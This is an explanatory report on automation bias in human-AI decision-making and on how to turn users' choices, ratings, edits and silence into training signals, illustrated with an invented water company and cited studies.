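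The setting may also contribute to over-reliance. The registration of the Pakistani trial, as MedPath reproduces it, lists time pressure, fatigue, financial incentives that favour speed, and diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes that someone else is responsible. At the invented company, the dispatcher may assume that managers have tested the advisor, while the managers assume that the dispatcher checks every plan. The trial didn't vary any of these factors, so they are only plausible causes.

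### Deciding before seeing the AI

Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

A common approach is cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The software may ask for their own answer first, or show advice only on request. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which advice on request reduced over-reliance. In the paper's own data, however, people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking rarely asked for advice, so they would miss good advice as well as bad.

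Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion also takes time and can make them defend their first answer. The professionals in Cabitza and colleagues' studies all answered first, and they mostly stuck to their answers. But Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians in the dermatology experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's opinion before and after they gave their own answers. The trial gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's opinion first. Physicians in the other group answered using conventional resources, entered their answers into the system and then saw the AI's analysis. Both groups also got a summary of where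 they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians who first answered on their own scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The gap between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On final diagnoses and next steps, though, the AI-first group did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). It also spent slightly less time per case (631 seconds against 688), but that difference could be due to chance.

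This trial's results favour showing the AI's opinion first, but the AI scored close to 90% on its own and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. When advice is that good, the order that makes people defer more will tend to look better. Even with this AI, advice lowered physicians' scores on final diagnoses and next steps in 8% of the cases where they had answered first.

The AI's opinion also depended on who answered first. When the AI received the physician's answers before writing its own, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with only 3% when it went first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the physician, so its second opinion was only partly independent. The software should therefore generate the AI's options before giving it the decider's answer, whichever the screen shows first.

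The invented company could ask for a blind diagnosis on a random tenth of faults and on every fault where an error would be very expensive. The random tenth would let the company measure reliance without slowing down the rest of the work.

### Paying for independent work

If people accept bad advice because checking isn't worth the effort, the company could pay them to check. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a bonus θ for correct independent work cancels the effect of effort when θ = λ / P(H), where λ is the effort the work takes and P(H) is the probability that the person gets it right. For the dispatcher who is right 80% of the time after ten minutes' work, the bonus would be 12.5 minutes' pay.

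They tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Without a bonus, each correct answer earned 6p. With a flat bonus, it earned 3p, plus another 3p if the person had chosen to classify the photograph alone. With a targeted bonus, the extra was 6p but applied only to photographs on which the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
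|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus improved accuracy most where human effort was most useful. But the overall gain was one percentage point, and people reported a heavier mental load and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying accuracy by photographs finished gives roughly 16.3 correct answers per person without a bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. Dispatchers with a queue of faults could therefore make the fewest correct decisions under the most accurate scheme.

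Some participants also gamed the bonuses by choosing to solve a case "independently" and then entering the AI's answer. The measured rate of such matches was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted one and 17% with none. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, but participants described copying the AI for the money.

For salaried dispatchers, making checks easier is more practical than paying a bonus for each one. The company could put the pressure record one click away and count time spent on checks as normal work. Both changes reduce λ without rewarding disagreement for its own sake.

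### Warnings beside the advice

A nudge is meant to change behaviour without removing any choices. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested nudges on 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician received six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious errors planted by the researchers. As the nudge, half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

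The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result is promising, but the intervention was more than a nudge, because the traffic light gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

The planted errors may also have made the method look better than it would be in use. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted into one model's answer, but they are less likely to spot a natural error if they learned from similar data and would make it themselves. Before the invented company pays for three more models, it should run them on its own advisor's past diagnoses and count how many wrong ones they flag and how many correct ones they flag by mistake.

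### Support that adapts to the person

Instead of giving everyone the same kind of help, software can learn which kind works for whom. Buçinca and colleagues built a system that chooses among four kinds of support, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and advice on request. They developed it in three steps:

1. They recorded 142 people choosing exercise plans for fictitious patients, with a random kind of support each time.
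2. An algorithm learned from those records which support led to the best results, given the AI's uncertainty and the person's characteristics, including how much they enjoy effortful thinking.
3. New participants used the resulting system, in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

The version that aimed for accuracy made people significantly more accurate than the fixed kinds of support did. In many cases the person and the AI together outperformed either alone, according to Harvard's engineering school.

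Another version, which aimed to teach people the task, was much less successful. It produced more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the data contained only a weak signal about learning and that none of the available kinds of support reliably taught people anything.

A company with a dozen dispatchers would struggle to copy this, because it would need to assign support at random for a while and classify its staff by personality. A simpler version could use only the advisor's confidence, for example by asking the dispatcher for a blind diagnosis whenever confidence is low.

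### Planted errors as a continuing test

The company could monitor live work by planting errors, as in the experiments. The software would occasionally show a dispatcher a diagnosis or plan that the company knows is wrong. After the dispatcher responds, and before any crew sets out, the software would reveal the test and show the real advice. The share of planted errors that dispatchers reject is an estimate of how well they would catch real ones.

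The invented company handles 300 faults a month, so planting an error in one of every 50 would give it about 72 results a year. If dispatchers rejected 60% of the planted errors, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. That many results would be enough to track the whole team but far too few to judge one dispatcher. Planting errors much more often would make the results less realistic, because people who constantly encounter errors look for them.

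The test has costs and blind spots:

- Each planted error takes up a dispatcher's time, so urgent faults should be exempt.
- Dispatchers may start to distrust sound advice. The company should tell them that tests happen, without saying when, and track the correct-switch rate to see whether under-reliance is rising.
- Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Reusing mistakes that the advisor actually made on past faults would help.
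- The company has to keep the planted cases out of the retraining data.

None of the studies above ran such a test for months in a real workplace, so its lasting effect on vigilance is unknown. The test's main advantage is that the company knows immediately which answer was wrong, whereas it may take weeks to discover a real fault.

### Loss of skill over time

People who rely on an AI may become worse at working without it, which would also increase over-reliance. In Holstein and colleagues' inequality, accepting the AI's answer is worthwhile more often when P(H), the person's own chance of being right, falls. The person then gets even less practice.

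The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

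The researchers used existing records and assigned nobody at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez names seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The association remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors, but the adjustment can't account for factors nobody recorded. At least one other colonoscopy team has reported no sign of lost skill.

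Even if the loss is real, patients may not have been worse off overall. In a separate randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Lost skill does harm when the AI is unavailable or wrong, which is when an organisation most needs its deciders.

Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well people work without AI, but notes that nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how large a change they could detect. The invented company would struggle to detect a modest change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 70% to 64%, it would need about 960 blind diagnoses before the fall and 960 after. Blind diagnoses on a tenth of faults provide only 30 a month, so each set would take more than two and a half years. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% would take about 90 diagnoses in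 each set, or three months per set.

The company therefore shouldn't wait for proof of a small decline. It could schedule regular shifts in which dispatchers diagnose routine faults first, then compare their answers with the advisor's and later with what the crew found. Trainees probably need these shifts most. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people don't seem to learn a task from recommendations with explanations, and can become overconfident in their ability to do it alone.

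## Turning choices and ratings into a training signal

How much a model can learn from its deciders depends on what the software recorded when they chose, because most of that information can't be reconstructed later. If the invented water company stores only the plan the dispatcher picked, nobody can find out afterwards which plans the dispatcher rejected.

### What to record

| Record | Example for one fault | What the company can't do without it |
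|---|---|---|
| Model version | March release | Separate feedback on the current model from feedback on an old one |
| Facts the model had | Pressure readings, callers' reports | Retrain at all, since training needs inputs as well as labels |
| Every option shown, and its position | Valve (left), clamp (middle), inspector (right) | Learn what the dispatcher passed over, or correct for position |
| How the software chose and ordered the options | Top three plans, random order | Work out how likely each plan was to appear there |
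| Choice, including "none of these" | Clamp | Learn which plans dispatchers prefer |
| Edits | Crew of three instead of two | Separate a plan that was fine from one the dispatcher had to rewrite |
| Rating, and who gave it | 4 out of 5, dispatcher 7 | Tell a good plan from the best of a bad set |
| Reason | The digger has broken down | Tell a bad plan from a good one that was impossible that day |
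| Waiting time and time taken | 3 seconds, then 95 seconds | Spot slow software and hasty choices |
| Outcome | Pressure normal after two weeks | Check the other records against results |

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept a log much like this for a code editor add-on that shows programmers two completions from different models. Programmers take one or keep typing. The log records each model's position and response time, the type of file and the user's ID. It includes the code only if the user's privacy settings allow it.

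The effect of waiting time on people's choices is hard to predict. Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to take either completion when they had to wait longer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found the opposite: waits were longer before accepted suggestions than before rejected ones, possibly because the model had more time to produce good code. A company that doesn't log waiting times could conclude that a plan was rejected because it was bad when the real reason was a slow server.

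Edits matter because people don't always take an option whole. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes programmers taking one line from a suggestion or combining parts of several. A log with only a "chosen" field would record the whole suggestion as chosen, including the parts the programmer didn't use.

### Choices, ratings and outcomes compared

Choices take no extra work to collect, but they show only which of the options on the screen the decider thought best, not whether that option was any good.

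A rating does show that, on a scale that people use differently. Suppose one dispatcher's ratings average 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A 4 is slightly below average for the first and far above it for the second. The usual correction is:

adjusted rating = (rating − dispatcher's average) / dispatcher's standard deviation

This gives −0.4 for the first dispatcher and 1.4 for the second. These values are misleading if the first dispatcher really does see better plans, for example because they work in an easier district. The company should therefore assign faults to dispatchers at random where it can, or compare dispatchers only on similar faults.

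An outcome is the signal closest to what the company wants, but it arrives late, depends partly on luck and exists only for the plan that the crew carried out. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, ran into these problems with the Chinese retailer JD.com. Purchases were rare and came long after the advice, so it was hard to tell which part of a conversation had led to one. They therefore trained the agent on purchases first and on customers' objections second, since objections help to explain why advice failed. A language model sorted the objections into types, such as complaints that the agent had ignored a requirement, and discarded cases where the customer had only changed the subject.

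Software companies also use quick substitutes for outcomes. GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that a new model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of characters that programmers accepted and kept by 20%. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues track whether an AI's edits stay in the code and whether the user's next message is a complaint. The water company could track whether a crew has to return to the same street within a month.

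A rating can't replace an outcome the rater never saw. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on their own work, using simulated users' reactions to decide which attempts to learn from. In one set of tasks, customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. A separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which customers had politely thanked the agent. The dispatchers are in a similar position when they rate a plan two weeks before the sensors show whether it worked. The company should store ratings and outcomes in separate fields so it can later check how well ratings predict outcomes.

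### A model of choice

The standard way to learn from choices is the multinomial logit model. It gives every option a score and assumes that people pick options with higher scores more often:

chance of picking option i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all options shown

Training then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more likely. For one choice, the adjustment is:

new score = old score + step size × (picked − chance)

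Here "picked" is 1 for the option that the decider chose and 0 for the others. Suppose the dispatcher picks the clamp and the step size is 0.5:

| Plan | Old score | Old chance | Change | New score | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the valve | 1.0 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Clamp the joint | 0.5 | 0.31 | +0.35 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Send an inspector | 0 | 0.19 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

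A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. In this example, a single choice put the clamp ahead of the valve. Real training uses much smaller steps and averages over many cases, so one choice by a tired dispatcher can't reverse the ranking. Because the scores come from the model's weights, each step also changes the scores of similar plans for other faults.

With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

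chance that A beats B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Chi and colleagues used it to rank ten AI models from 11,604 choices.

The multinomial logit model handles near-duplicates badly. If a valve plan and a clamp plan have equal scores, it predicts that dispatchers will pick each half the time. Adding a second valve plan that differs only in the make of the valve lowers the clamp plan's predicted share to a third. But dispatchers would probably still pick the clamp plan about half the time and split the rest between the two valve plans. A model trained on those records would score the clamp plan higher than either valve plan. This is another reason to remove near-duplicates before showing the options.

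### "None of these", ratings and edits

Adding the same number to every option's score doesn't change the chance that each option is chosen. Three excellent plans and three terrible ones can therefore produce identical choices, so a model trained only on choices can't learn which set is better.

Treating "none of these" as an extra option with a fixed score of 0 solves this. If the plans score 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the predicted chance that the dispatcher rejects them all is 6%. If every plan scores 2 points lower, the chance rises to 34%. When a dispatcher presses "none of these", training lowers the scores of all three plans. If the dispatcher then writes a plan, it can be recorded as an option that beat the others.

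Ratings provide the same kind of anchor. The developers can train the model to predict both the dispatcher's choice and a plan's adjusted rating. But if dispatchers rate only the plan they picked, the model gets no ratings for the others. For a tenth of faults, the company could ask dispatchers to also rate one of the other plans, selected at random.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to use an edit as training data. The model can be trained to copy the edited text, to prefer the edited version to the original, or to produce text that needs less editing. Copying works well if people fix everything, but if they fix only the worst part, the text the model copies still contains the other faults. The preference remains valid in that case, because the edited version is still better than the original.

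### Two ways to revise the model

Developers can combine choices, ratings and outcomes to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much deciders will like an option. They then use its predictions as rewards for training the AI advisor, a method called reinforcement learning. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the advisor's old version. The reward model can score plans that no dispatcher has seen, but the advisor may learn to produce plans that it wrongly scores highly.

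The alternative is to train the advisor directly on pairs of preferred and rejected options. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the Bradley-Terry model and replaces the score of an option with:

score = β × log(new model's probability of producing the option / old model's probability)

The setting β controls how far the new model may move from the old one, with lower values allowing more change. Suppose the old advisor produced a clamp plan with probability 0.2 and a valve plan with probability 0.4, and a dispatcher preferred the clamp. If partly trained weights give both a probability of 0.3, the ratios of new to old probability are 1.5 and 0.75. With β = 1, the implied chance that the dispatcher prefers the clamp is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.75) = 67%, and further training raises it. DPO needs no reward model or new feedback during training, but it learns only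 from the pairs in the log.

Misra and colleagues tested direct methods on summaries and emails. A language model simulated a user who edited texts to fit hidden preferences. In some of the training data the user was thorough and fixed everything that didn't fit, and in the rest the user fixed only part of it. The table shows how much the thorough user later edited, relative to the length of the text, so lower is better.

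| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Copying and DPO in one training run | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Train all three, then pick by live results | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

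No method was best in every case. DPO was best for emails, but it made one set of summaries worse than they were without retraining, and it tended to produce models with repetitive output. Training several versions and choosing between them based on live results was never the best method, but it had the smallest worst-case shortfall. Misra and colleagues didn't test the reward-model route because it was hard to implement, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two main ways is better.

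A team may have too few recorded choices to rely on them for the main training. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch of an Alibaba tool that suggests follow-up questions to shoppers. The team had a few thousand clicks, while an earlier method had needed more than 20 million interaction records. They used the clicks only to give the model a reasonable starting point. For the main training, a larger language model scored each suggestion on whether the assistant could answer it, whether it was factually sound and whether it moved the conversation forward. The team multiplied the three scores, so a suggestion that failed on one couldn't make up for it on the others. In a live test, shoppers placed 8.47% more orders with this version than with a simpler version that also used reinforcement learning.

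With 300 faults a month, the invented company has too few choices to retrain a large model on them alone. It could instead fit a small reward model with a dozen features, such as cost, repair type and hours without water, and use it only to rank plans that the advisor already generates. This can't teach the advisor new kinds of repair, but managers can inspect every weight.

### How Cursor trains its Tab model

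Cursor has far more data and described a very direct use of it in September 2025. Unwanted suggestions from its Tab model distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

One solution is a filter. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, GitHub Copilot had a separate small model in 2022 that calculated a score from 11 features, such as whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions, so it built the threshold into the reward:

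| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects it | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above 0 only if p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion below that. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Jackson and colleagues give these numbers as an illustration. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

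Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method. The model varies its behaviour at random, and training makes suggestions more likely if they earned high rewards and less likely if they earned low ones:

direction of the update = average of (reward × direction that makes the suggestion more likely)

The formula requires an average over suggestions from the current version of the model. Feedback on those suggestions is called on-policy data. After each update, the feedback already collected is about an earlier version's suggestions. For example, if the water company's advisor often proposed clamps in January but the February version rarely does, January's records contain a lot about clamps and little about what the advisor now proposes.

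Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. When it published its account, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and nearly all the benefit came from fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

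This is good evidence that the training achieved its aim, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was better. The method would also be hard to copy. In later work on Composer, Cursor found that even with on-policy data, the signal was so noisy that each update needed a large batch of interactions. The invented company's advisor would take years to collect enough feedback for a few such updates, so methods that can reuse old records suit it better.

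### Position effects

People favour some positions on a screen regardless of what is there. Copilot Arena showed programmers two completions in random order, and those who took one chose the top one 86% of the time. Without a position effect, the figure would have been about 50%. The median time to choose was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one, which suggests that programmers compared the two more carefully before choosing the bottom one. The top one was also easier to accept, because it took one key instead of two.

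Random ordering stops the position effect from favouring any particular plan, but the effect still weakens the signal. Suppose a dispatcher unaffected by position would choose the better of two plans 73% of the time. If the position effect were as strong as in Copilot Arena, they would choose it 94% of the time when it came first and 31% when it came second. That averages 63%, which cuts the better plan's margin over the other by about half.

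A better correction is to add a bonus for each position to the scores in the choice model, estimate the bonuses from randomly ordered cases, and leave them out when ranking plans. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) takes a simpler approach, keeping only the Copilot Arena cases where the programmer took the second completion, on the grounds that some people take the first with hardly any comparison. The filter discards most of the data. In the dispatcher example, it would also exaggerate the difference, because the better plan would win 84% of the remaining cases.

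The company should tell dispatchers the order is random. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* believed the software had ranked its suggestions and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted.

### Inverse-propensity weights

Older records may come from a time when the software always put its favourite first. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed a correction for search engines, where people rarely look far down the page. The propensity of a position is the chance that someone examines the result there. Each click gets a weight of:

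weight = 1 / propensity

To estimate the propensities, the search engine occasionally swaps its top result with one lower down and compares how often people click the same result in each place. Suppose the invented company does this and finds that dispatchers pick the same plan 50% of the time in the first column but 20% in the third, so the third column's propensity relative to the first is 20% / 50% = 0.4. In the old records, dispatchers picked valve plans 40 of the 100 times they appeared in the first column and clamp plans 20 of the 100 times they appeared in the third. The weighted counts are 40 for the valve and 20 / 0.4 = 50 for the clamp, so clamp plans are probably more popular than valve plans when dispatchers notice them.

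The correction depends on three assumptions:

- Every good option had some chance of the decider examining it. No weight can recover an option that nobody could see.
- The propensity depends only on things in the log. If dispatchers skip the third column when they are tired, the company would need a record of tiredness or something close to it, such as hours into the shift.
- The estimated propensities are about right. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small ones did little harm, while underestimating them could make the results worse.

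The weights also increase the influence of chance. With a propensity of 0.05, one accidental click counts as 20. In simulations, as data grew, rankings trained with the weights came close to those trained on complete relevance judgements, while rankings trained without correcting for position stopped improving. With little data, however, the uncorrected rankings were better. Clipping, which sets a minimum for the propensity and so a maximum for the weight, reduced this problem. In a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, a ranking trained on 21 days of weighted clicks significantly outperformed the existing hand-tuned one.

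*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) reports that a leading correction works on simulated clicks but does less well on real ones from the Chinese search engine Baidu. One reason it gives is that a click depends on the quality of the whole list as well as on position. This matters even more for repair plans, because a dispatcher can pick only one, and a good plan can lose to a better one in the same list. The choice model with position bonuses accounts for that competition, so the company should prefer it and use propensity weights as a rough check on old records.

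Companies can also estimate propensities without experimenting on users. Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh (2025), in *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data*, used a language model to estimate them for the travel site Viator, which shows its results in a grid. A ranking trained with these estimates matched the existing one on the standard measure and beat it by about 2% on a version weighted to correct for position. The gain is small, and the weighted measure will tend to favour a ranking trained to make the same correction.

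### Options that nobody saw

If the advisor scores flushing the pipe too low, the software never shows that plan, so dispatchers never pick it and the log never contains evidence that the score was wrong. The only remedy is to show such plans occasionally. For 5% of faults, the company could replace the last plan on the list with a random lower-scoring one that is safe and meets the minimum score. It has to record each plan's chance of appearing so that it can weight the results. With 300 faults a month, this would produce about 15 such cases a month, enough to discover that dispatchers often want a plan the advisor ignores but too few to measure small differences.

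### Silence is not rejection

Many systems never ask people for explicit feedback. Only 1% to 3% of users give a language model's answers a thumbs up or down, according to a figure cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Most of the evidence is therefore implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as copying an answer or moving on. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) analysed 395 cases where a chatbot proposed how to proceed. Users explicitly agreed in 7% of cases and refused in 3.5%. They went along with the proposal without saying so in 41% and didn't take it up in 24%.

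Treating silence as rejection turns many satisfied users into unhappy ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate two causes of a reaction:

chance of a visible reaction = chance that the user likes the answer × chance that a user who likes it reacts

If users like 60% of answers and copy half of those, they copy 30% of all answers. They like another 30% without copying them, so they like 43% of the answers they don't copy. The chance of copying also varies, since people copy facts more often than small talk.

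The method estimates both chances for each answer and counts a silent case as partly positive and partly negative. It was tested on three sets of ratings after many of the positive ones were hidden. On one set, its reward model explained 31% of the variation in true preferences, compared with 12% when silence counted as rejection and 28% for the best alternative. Plain propensity weighting explained only 6%, because it still treated the silent cases as negative.

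The main objection is that the log shows only the product of two chances, the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes it copies it. Users who like 60% of answers and copy half of those leave the same record as users who like half and copy 60% of those. The method has to separate the two chances using patterns across answers, and its guarantee holds only if it does so correctly. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated reactions followed the formula the method assumes. The method's advantage over treating silence as rejection shrank as more satisfied users reacted, so it may be easier to get more users to react than to correct for their silence.

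Another approach is to collect better evidence of what people prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 people as they read language models' answers. Predictions of which of two answers people preferred were 55% accurate from the text alone and 64% accurate with this data added. Mouse movements were more useful than gaze, especially for long answers that people had to scroll through. The invented company could log which plans' evidence a dispatcher opened, without filming its staff. Passing over a plan is much better evidence of rejection if the dispatcher studied it first than if they never looked at it.

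When a reaction is unclear, it may be safest not to train on it. One of Kongsilp's first attempts at interpreting reactions mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of its five test runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict and ignored the reaction if not. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of a model that judged its own work. The remaining examples were still mostly correct, but there were too few of them. The company can avoid some of this trade-off because its dispatchers have to pick a plan or press "none of these", which gives it at least one clear answer for every fault.

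## When the recorded choices repeat the model's own errors

A decider's clear answer can be wrong because of the model. When the AI advisor proposes a wrong plan and the dispatcher accepts it, the log records that plan as the right answer. The developers then train the next version to propose the same plan for similar faults. If they also test the new version against the log, its score rises each time it repeats the mistake. A label that someone recorded after seeing the model's suggestion is an influenced label, so if a system always shows its options first, every choice in its log is an influenced label.

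### How agreement hides errors

Suppose the invented water company's advisor proposes one plan for each fault, each fault has exactly one right plan, and the advisor is right 80% of the time. Dispatchers accept 98% of the right plans. They also accept 60% of the wrong ones, because checking takes effort and the advisor is usually right. A year later they trust the advisor more and accept 75% of the wrong plans, although it has not improved.

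| Per 100 faults | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 80 × 0.98 = 78.4 | 80 × 0.98 = 78.4 |
| Wrong plans accepted | 20 × 0.60 = 12 | 20 × 0.75 = 15 |
| Measured agreement | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| Wrong plans that the dispatcher corrects | 8 | 5 |
| Right labels in the log | 86.4 | 83.4 |

The last two rows generously assume that dispatchers find the right plan whenever they reject a wrong one.

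As agreement rises from 90.4% to 93.4%, the number of errors that enter the data as confirmed answers rises from 12 to 15 in every 100 cases. A manager who sees only the rise in agreement will probably conclude that the advisor is improving. The log is even more misleading as a test of a new model. A perfect model would match only the right labels, so it would score 86.4% at first and 83.4% a year later, well below the flawed model it ought to replace.

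Retraining on the log could still improve the advisor, because at first the dispatchers correct 8 of its 20 errors and replace fewer than 2 of its right plans with wrong ones. But the advisor can't learn from the log to avoid the other 12 errors, which the dispatchers also failed to notice.

### How far suggestions move people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this influence in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main dataset was 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three ways: a line of suggested tags, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlighted answers in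 the form itself. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and with 200 excerpts from Boston.

The suggestions saved no time. The control group took 54 seconds per excerpt and the groups with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79, though some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them and 81% to 87% after seeing them. Telling people that the labels came from AI didn't prevent the increase. The control group found only 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while the group with plain text suggestions found 19. A health department would draw different conclusions about people's motives depending on which set of labels it used.

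The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the reference labels. Recall is the share of the reference labels that the model finds. If a model gives a theme to 20 excerpts, 12 of them correctly, and the theme really occurs in 15, its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.69, where a perfect score on each measure is 1.

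| Theme | GPT-4's F1 against unaided labels | GPT-4's F1 against labels made with its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust and relationships with community organisations | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The future after the pandemic | 0.81 | 0.81 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the largest rise, 0.56 for health education and support, came entirely from changes in what people wrote down.

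Some of those changes may have been improvements. Annotators with suggestions said they understood the task better, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that they would have missed. But about 12% of annotators failed the test questions that the researchers had mixed in, whether or not they had suggestions. Those questions covered only clear cases, so they don't show whether the suggestions helped with ambiguous ones.

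That uncertainty makes subjective tasks the hard case. Somebody can look up a street name that an AI misreads, but whether a speaker is describing "health education" depends on what the reader counts as education, and unaided annotators often disagreed on such questions. They have little reason to reject a plausible suggestion, and no later event proves it wrong. Showing everyone the same suggestion also makes them agree with each other more, which researchers normally take as a sign of good labels. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them and 38% when the form highlighted them. For the dispatchers, this risk is greater for ratings and decisions about trade-offs than for diagnoses, because a crew can check a diagnosis by digging up the valve.

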